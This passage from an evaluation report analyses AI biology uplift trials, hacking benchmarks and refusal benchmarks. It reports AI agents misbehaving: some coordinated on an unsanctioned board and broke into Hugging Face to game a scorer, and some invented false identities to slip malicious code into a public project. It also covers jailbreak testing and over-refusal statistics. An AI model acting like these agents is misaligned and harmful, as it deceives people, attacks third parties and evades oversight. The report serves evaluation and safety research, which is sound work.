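The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the 6.6% success rate seen without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models truly doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance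 of detecting that increase.

Other results were slightly better for people with models. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

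The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. They chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a result on the outcome they had fixed in advance. Still, the models more likely than not helped a little.

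The participants' records suggest why the help was limited. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA-assembly task they often got sequences and materials wrong. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph can show what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants with access to models had a lower opinion of them at the end than in the second week.

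The setting was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they could work only during the sessions, for eight weeks, and couldn't ask another person for help.

Smaller studies add little to this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, with or without OpenAI's o1. The pilot had no more than about ten participants, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck, so it was better suited to finding obstacles than to measuring success. AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely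 to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success for cell culture. Where the link exists, it may mean only that persistent people both ask more questions and do better experiments.

### Can both results be right?

AISI's protocol study found a large effect, and the laboratory trial found none on its main outcome. The first measured whether people could write a workable plan, and the second measured whether they could do the laboratory work, where someone with a workable plan can still contaminate the cells.

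If the advantage in planning had carried over in full, multiplying the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.7, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, or 19 of the 77 people. Four succeeded, and the top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to about 17%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against an effect that large on the physical work, at least for those models and users, but poor evidence against a smaller effect that might still matter.

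*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gets the balance about right. It says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", but also notes signs of modest help with individual tasks. Reporting the trial as proof that models don't help novices would be as misleading as reporting AISI's figure of 4.7 as a fivefold increase in the number of people who can make a virus.

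### The "could not rule out" standard

Developers could once argue that their models posed little biological risk because the models knew less than experts. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, explains that this argument failed once models outscored experts on most of the written tests. The high scores didn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, but developers could no longer use low scores to rule it out.

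Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 on this basis. It said it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. One factor, according to Zhang and colleagues, was a set of company trials in which the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI reasons similarly about GPT-6 Astra. The model passed three of the four warning scores, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High, adding that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

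Anthropic has since become more certain about known weapons, and now says that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make one. It is less certain about new types of weapon, where rare expertise is the main obstacle. It decided that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for these, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

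"Could not rule out" is a sound standard for deciding when to add safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when the probability that a model gives meaningful help, multiplied by the expected harm they would then prevent, outweighs their downsides. With a harm as large as a pandemic, even a small probability is enough. Waiting for proof would also take too long. METR reports that the laboratory trial needed a team of four for more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to build, and a company that hosts its own model can relax them later if the danger turns out to be small.

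However, the standard places a real burden on legitimate users. Anthropic says it accepted that some legitimate biology questions would be diverted from Fable 5 to a weaker model because misuse could be catastrophic. The safeguards could also stay in place indefinitely. Tests can't prove that an ability is absent, so a developer that has failed to rule out the risk for one model will probably fail for every later one too. To avoid this, a developer could state in advance what result would lead it to relax its safeguards, such as a laboratory trial whose confidence interval excluded any increase above a certain size.

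"Could not rule out" is much weaker as evidence of danger. It describes the limits of the developer's tests. A government that treated every High rating as proof that novices can now make weapons would be claiming more than OpenAI does. The phrase also gives less support to decisions with large downsides, such as withholding a useful model altogether. As *C* rises, a developer needs an estimate of *p*, which written tests can't provide.

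### Physical barriers, or outdated trials?

The best evidence that physical barriers still dominate is the laboratory trial, in which more than 90% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without a model, despite having a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time. Chan and colleagues conclude from their review that models help mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, whereas a biological attack requires someone to get equipment and materials and make them work.

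The trial's results may not hold for current models, because it tested models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the trial's last few weeks, and none used a model from 2026. SecureBio's index of biological test scores has kept rising since then. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis which argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus. A novice might still be unable to follow accurate guidance, but having it would remove one cause of failure in the trial.

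The details of the trial give some support to this view. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it. DNA assembly went much worse than expected, partly because models gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Choosing the right sequence is a digital task, and models have improved at those. A trial with today's models could have a noticeably different result if such mistakes were what stopped people, but it might not if the obstacle was clumsy technique. Robots could eventually matter too, since Chan and colleagues describe an AI-controlled system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

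The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory, but only weak evidence that the same is true of the models of late 2026. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether written tests still predict anything about physical work. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of biology questions, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

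Repeating the trial with novices would leave out experts, who may gain most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more and will come first, because experts already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them meaningful help with dual-use work, though it still needed their judgement. A trial could test how much models help experts by giving teams of trained biologists a harmless research problem, with and without a model. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run than novice trials, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before.

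## What do tests of hacking capability show?

Hacking tests can come much closer to the real activity than biology tests can. Evaluators use four main kinds, from least to most realistic: capture-the-flag puzzles, exploit development on real software, attacks on simulated networks, and attacks on real systems with the owner's permission. By mid-2026 the leading models could solve almost all of AISI's longest puzzles, write complete exploits for about half of a set of difficult browser flaws, and take over an undefended simulated company network in most attempts. There is much less evidence about what they could do to a network with competent defenders.

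### Puzzles and task length

AISI has 96 small, self-contained hacking tasks, which it sorts by the experience a person would need. The easiest suit someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest normally require at least ten years in the field. AISI found that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025.

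On CAISI's own set of 285 difficult puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But when CAISI tested the same models on exploit development, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the available goals and GPT-5.5 only 40.7%. A good puzzle score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can attack real software.

AISI also tracks how fast models are improving by measuring the length of task, in expert working time, that they complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's estimate of eight months the previous November. The newer rate means nearly sixfold growth in a year, rather than almost threefold.

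Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time for hacking of 5.7 months since 2024.

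The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. The task lengths are less certain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. Its tasks are too short to show which. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. The trend is good evidence about models up to early 2026, but it can't be used to set an upper limit on what later models can do.

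### Exploits for real software

Tests of exploit development use known flaws in real programs. Wang and colleagues assembled 898 tasks for ExploitGym, of which 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages), and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system. Each task ends in success or failure. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that a single pass-or-fail result hides how far a model got. A model that can only crash a program is much less dangerous than one that can almost take control of it, but both would fail.

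ExploitBench instead gives credit for 16 milestones, which Lee and Brumley group into five stages.

| Stage | Milestones | What the agent has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its input reaches the flawed code |
| Triggering | 3 | Its input makes the program misbehave or crash |
| Limited control | 4 | It can read and change memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain attacks |
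| General control | 5 | It can read and change memory beyond the sandbox |
| Full control | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its own choosing |

The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, all reported in 2024 or later. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a complete exploit for any of these flaws. Lee and Brumley left all of V8's normal defences on, whereas GPT-5.5's 120 ExploitGym exploits came from tests with standard defences off.

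The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. An attacker is in a similar position when a software update has come out but many people haven't installed it yet. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can discover an unknown flaw.

A program checks each milestone by running the agent's exploit against fresh random values, so an agent can't pass by printing the expected answer. Each agent gets 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because a time limit penalises slow models. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

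Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, which routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox, and for just one flaw. It ran code of its own choosing on that flaw only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. Coaching the agents partway through sometimes saved time but did not get any other public model to full control. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) separately reports the share of attempts that reach the top two stages, because public models had tended to get stuck there.

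### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

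Kimi K3's 32% score measures the milestones it reached, not the share of browser flaws it can exploit, so it is compatible with the zero result. A model that triggered every flaw but never gained any control would reach 5 of the 16 milestones, which would give it a score of 31% if all 16 applied to every flaw.

If the 41 flaws were a random sample, zero successes on them would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar flaws. The institutes also ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from this benchmark alone.

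GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment, up from 21.4% in CAISI's own report about two weeks earlier. Neither publication explains the change. CAISI put the standard error of its score at 0.9 points. If the later score was about as precise, the gap is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so chance could only just explain it. A different set-up could also explain it. CAISI had used its own version of the benchmark, with a setting called AutoNudge switched on, and the joint assessment doesn't state whether the institutes did the same. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more reliable because both scores come from the same publication.

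### A simulated company network

An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones tests whether an agent can put the parts together. The simulated network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack has 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

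Each agent typically gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

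Averages don't show why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at around step 11. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Better agent software might fix the second problem but would do less for a lack of hacking skill.

Kimi K3's one complete attack proves that it can finish the range, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed success rate, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

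[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, this gives a range of about 1.8% to 40.4%. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still complete at most one of ten attacks about 5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 2% would complete at least one about 18% of the time.

An attacker making repeated, independent attempts would need an average of 50 per success at a 2% rate, but only two or three at 40%. The uncertainty also weakens the comparison with the leading models. By a standard test (Fisher's exact test), the difference between 1 in 10 and 7 in 10 is statistically significant, but the difference between 1 in 10 and 6 in 10 just misses significance. The gap between steps 17 and 28.5 is more informative because it uses the progress made in every attempt.

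Results can also change without a new model. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the version it had tested before release. The later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so.

### What ranges leave out

Real companies often have staff and software that look for intruders. The Last Ones has neither, and an agent is not penalized for doing things that would set off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, it would get through all of them undetected only about 19% of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). A model that completes 70% of its attacks on an undefended network would then complete only about 14%. The 5% is invented, and an agent that knew about the defenders might behave more carefully, but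 the example shows how much an undefended range could overstate a model's chances against a defended network.

The designers also built a route through the network, so an agent that keeps looking will eventually find something. A well-run company might have fixed the weaknesses the agent needs. But a large network may offer many routes that no designer would think to include.

AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's result only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. That is still a serious ability, since many small organisations have weak defences. AISI plans to add active defences to its test ranges, which would make the results better evidence about larger organisations.

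### Evidence from real systems

Testing a model on a real system, with the owner's permission, shows whether it can find weaknesses that no test designer planted. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. AISI also notes that defenders have reported big advances in finding software flaws with recent models.

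Defensive work is good evidence that models can find weaknesses nobody planted, but weaker evidence that they can carry out a whole attack, because defenders usually have the source code, don't have to hide, and can stop once they find the flaw. Organisations also have good reason to keep detailed results private until they have fixed the problems, so successes and failures are hard to count.

The most detailed evidence of attacks on real targets comes from two tests that went wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.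 They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The attack succeeded against a real company, where nobody had planted a route for the agents to find. METR also found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some ran experiments that helped the group but risked failing their own task. AISI's ranges test one agent at a time, so they could understate what a large group can do. Few criminals could run hundreds of frontier agents for days, though a state or a large criminal organisation might be able to.

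In the other case, at AISI later the same month, the attacks failed. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 attempts. In 10 of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 attempts. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent cases.

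In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but considers that some efforts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

The two cases suggest that range results exaggerate some abilities and miss others. An alert person can stop an agent that would have faced no opposition on a range. Agents can also find routes, deceive people and cooperate in ways that ranges were not designed to measure. Neither case gives a success rate, because nobody planned the attacks or chose a representative set of targets. The safest conclusion is that leading models are a real threat to weakly defended networks, and that nobody has measured how often they would succeed against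 strong defences.

### Safer tests and their cost

AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters, as is common in capability tests, and had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models, and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The design of the test made the problem worse. Mistakes in some instructions made the task appear unsolvable to agents unless they went beyond it, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistakes only partly explain the behavior.

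On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test, and staff stopped all the attempts within an hour. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that it was able to resume most testing after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor tests as they run, and reviewing how it designs them. It had said earlier that evaluators would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

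The incident also made the measurements less reliable, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Calculations like the Wilson interval assume that attempts are independent, which they are not if one agent can help the next.

Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download software. Evaluators can put copies of common tools inside the sealed network, but they have to guess which ones an agent will need. They also have to be careful when comparing scores from before and after the restriction, since a new model could look weaker than an old one only because it had less access. Live monitoring can similarly make a model look weaker, because it may stop an attempt that would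 have succeeded.

Cutting off internet access prevents one kind of cheating, because the agent can't look up a published solution. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking capability. Simulated employees could replace the real people whom an agent might try to deceive. Evaluators can also add defenders and alarms inside a sealed network, which would probably improve realism more than open internet access does. The benefits of the restrictions therefore seem to outweigh the losses.

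*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, gives guidance on hacking tests in which evaluators have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents can access, using login credentials that staff can quickly cancel, and practising emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to keep an agent within bounds, and AISI's experience shows why technical barriers are also needed.

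### Models released since August 2026

AISI has published little about the hacking ability of the newest models. Through late October, its blog listed no such results for any model released since August. Its one published test of GPT-6 Astra from that period found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The test measured the model's propensity to attack, not how difficult an attack it could complete.

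The pause in testing probably explains part of the gap, and AISI may also have had less access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The report relied on unnamed sources, but a senior US official defended the request as the policy for every new frontier model. If the policy continues, people in Britain may be able to use a model before their government has an independent measurement of it.

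## How do evaluators test whether a released model can be made to help?

Most of the biology and hacking results so far came from models with at least some of their safeguards off. Evaluators find out what ordinary users can get by testing the product as the developer offers it, with its refusals and filters working. SecureBio tests models as close to that state as it can, and also asks for versions without safeguards to see what someone would gain by getting past them. A developer may protect the same model differently for different customers, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting separate results for each major version offered.

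Evaluators use five main measures.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct requests | What someone gets by asking plainly | People who reword the request or hide its purpose |
| Compliance under known jailbreaks | Whether published attacks still work | New attacks |
| Useful detail in the answer | How much of the requested material the user gets | Whether it is correct and whether the user can act on it |
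| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | How costly it is to find a new attack | How cheap the attack is to reuse |
| Wrongful refusals | The cost to legitimate users | How well the safeguards stop misuse |

### Direct requests and public jailbreaks

CAISI used the first three measures on GLM-5.2. It wrote 30 hacking requests, covering subjects such as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much of this work can also be legitimate and a neutral request would have been hard to score. Other AI models judged whether each answer fully complied. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the requests.

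CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model, as a sensible attacker would. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. This is good evidence of what people can get from the model by copying a jailbreak from the internet, but weak evidence of what they could get by writing their own.

To measure detail, CAISI listed relevant keywords for each question and calculated the share that appeared in the answer. The best jailbreak tended to lower that share in GLM-5.2's answers about hacking. If a jailbreak raised compliance from 10% to 30% but cut the share of keywords in each compliant answer from 80% to 40%, the average detail per request would rise by only half, from 8% to 12%, even though compliance had tripled.

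An answer can contain all the right keywords and still be wrong. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that automated judges without specialist knowledge rely on superficial cues in technical subjects, which leaves a large gap between their scores and the real risk. Its own scoring method looks up relevant material and compares the answer with it. This method agreed with experts more closely than the alternatives did, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

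In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI ran the American models with their public filters on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who had downloaded it might. The comparison reflects what users of each model would encounter. Because the American results combine the effects of training and filters, they don't show that Z.ai's refusal training was weaker. Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

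### How the framing changes the score

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's browser-exploit tasks and counted how many messages each model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. Because there were only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%, which is still well below half.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the user doesn't sound malicious. That is probably right, but the two tests differed in more than the user's stated purpose. The 30 malicious requests were single messages, while the exploit tasks were long and involved software tools. GLM-5.2 may have learned to refuse in conversation but not while working as an agent. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by giving a model the same exploit task twice, once stating a malicious purpose and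 once stating none.

The exploit tasks better indicate what a competent criminal could get, because a criminal can easily leave out the purpose of a request. Novices may not need much skill to get help either. In the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They were working on a researcher's questions, so they had no malicious purpose to reveal.

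A model's refusal rate can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein-design questions. They also tried four alternative system prompts on five of the models, using the same 36 questions each time. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points. For the other three models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A business that builds a product on one of those three models could make it much more or less cautious without meaning to.

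The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues sorted answers into five classes, from full compliance to no relevant response. Across all the models, 30.2% of responses declined the task or deflected it. The figure rose to 47.3% when they included responses that were irrelevant, empty or gave only part of what the user wanted. Half of the 18 most advanced models in the study often hedged on the riskiest questions but still helped, which a simple count of refusals would not show.

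### Dangerous questions and harmless ones

A model that refused everything would do perfectly on a test made up only of dangerous requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a SecureBio benchmark, therefore also measure how often models refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three sets:

- 249 questions about the most dangerous knowledge, which models should refuse for all general users.
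- 149 questions about dual-use research, which models should refuse for the public but could answer for verified researchers.
- 144 questions about harmless biology, including harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, which models should always answer.

The researchers put each question to 52 models ten times. If a model answered, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained the requested information. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer.

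Refusal rates on the first two sets together ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. The most cautious models tended to refuse more of the harmless questions, mainly those close to a dangerous subject. An ordinary biology student would therefore get answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than 76.3% of the time.

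Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because most users are legitimate. Suppose one biology question in 1,000 is malicious, and a model refuses 95% of the malicious questions and 2% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it would refuse 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate questions for each malicious one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 95 answers would have done and how much legitimate users lost from the 1,998 refusals. A student who has to look something up elsewhere loses little, but a single refusal can stop an entire automated research project.

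A high average refusal rate can hide a serious gap in a model's safeguards. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous subject, which the researchers don't name. That subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. A model can therefore refuse about 95% of the questions overall and still answer nearly everything an attacker asks about that subject.

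Marshall and colleagues reran four models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after first testing them.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first run | Dangerous questions refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the scores as changing "from one day to the next". The reruns can't show how fast the scores changed, but they suggest why Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose. Google's filters accounted for none of its refusals in the first run and almost all of them in July. Evaluators should therefore date their safeguard scores, and a government that relies on one should repeat the test.

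Gemini's change also shows that a developer can block more dangerous questions without blocking many more harmless ones. Its refusals of dangerous questions rose by 28 points, while its score on the harmless set changed by about two at most. Models that already refuse nearly all dangerous questions would have to block more harmless ones for each further gain, because the dangerous questions they still answer are harder to tell apart from harmless ones.

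*BioTIER* supports CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2 in biology. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% of the dangerous questions, more than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 but far less than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. However, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous questions in *BioTIER* and about 95% of all the questions in *RefusalBench*, the highest rate of any model in that test. Both tests cover biology, but their questions, system prompts and scoring rules differ, so neither result alone shows whether Kimi K2.6 is well or poorly safeguarded.

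*BioTIER* does not test jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations or languages other than English, and it counts a wrong answer the same as a right one. One model's score also doesn't show whether the user could get an answer elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, so someone Claude refuses can often ask another model, though the answer may be worse.

Developers have begun to use the benchmark to test their own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 62.9% on the most dangerous set and 67.3% on dual-use research. It also warns that a high refusal rate doesn't show how much harm comes from refusing legitimate biology requests.

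### When the same answer helps both sides

A security team can use an exploit for a recently fixed browser flaw to check whether its own computers are still vulnerable, but a criminal can use the same exploit to attack computers that haven't been updated. GLM-5.2 will write such an exploit, and whether that is a fault depends on who is likely to ask, how much damage the attackers among them could do, and how much the defenders would lose if the model refused.

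These considerations can be put in a simple formula. For a given kind of request, let *m* be the share of people asking who are malicious, *H* the average extra harm each of them would do with the answer, and *B* the average benefit to each legitimate user. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *m*)*B* > *mH*

If *H* is 10,000 times as large as *B*, the model should answer only if fewer than about one asker in 10,000 is malicious. Nobody knows these values precisely, but verification lowers *m*, so a developer might reasonably answer a question from a verified researcher and refuse the same question from an anonymous account.

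Current models don't seem to weigh risks and benefits in this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. Unlike earlier tests, which relied on openly harmful requests, DualChem uses realistic questions that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes, on topics such as designing molecules and making substances. Experts assembled the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

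Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious the dual-use risk was. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered.

Answering isn't necessarily wrong, since most people who ask about chemistry have good reasons. More worryingly, models were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the researchers had expected them to refuse more often in such cases. If a model's judgement of the risk has no effect on its answer, training it to recognise dual-use questions more accurately won't make it safer.

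A model that is right two times in three could waste a novice's time, though an expert could pick out the correct answers. A developer shouldn't count those errors as a safeguard, because its next model will probably make fewer of them.

*RefusalBench* tests whether models can tell questions apart by risk. It has 47 groups of three questions, each asking for the same protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a protein from a toxin or one of the most tightly regulated organisms. Weidener and colleagues calculate a score called Youden's *J*:

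*J* = refusal rate on the riskiest questions − refusal rate on the harmless ones

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything, and 1 if it refuses only the riskiest questions. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest questions. Neither result would have been visible from refusal rates alone.

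However, a high *J* is not always desirable. One of the riskiest questions involves designing a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. A model that refuses because the toxin is on a government list gets credit for caution, even if the refusal harms medicine more than it hinders an attacker. Results are easier to interpret for the separate set of 15 questions that any well-safeguarded model should refuse, because each is a request for practical help in making something more harmful. Three models, including Mistral Large 3, refused only one of 75 attempts at these questions.

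Developers increasingly consider who is asking when they handle dual-use requests. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI adapted for security work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Treating users differently lets a developer help defenders without giving everyone the same help. But people can share credentials or impersonate someone, and Marshall and colleagues point out that a verified identity doesn't prove good intentions.

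Evaluators therefore need to test more than one kind of account. If an ordinary account gets a refusal and a vetted account gets an exploit, the safeguards also depend on how hard it is to get vetted, which none of the benchmarks in this section measures.

### How long it takes an expert to find a jailbreak

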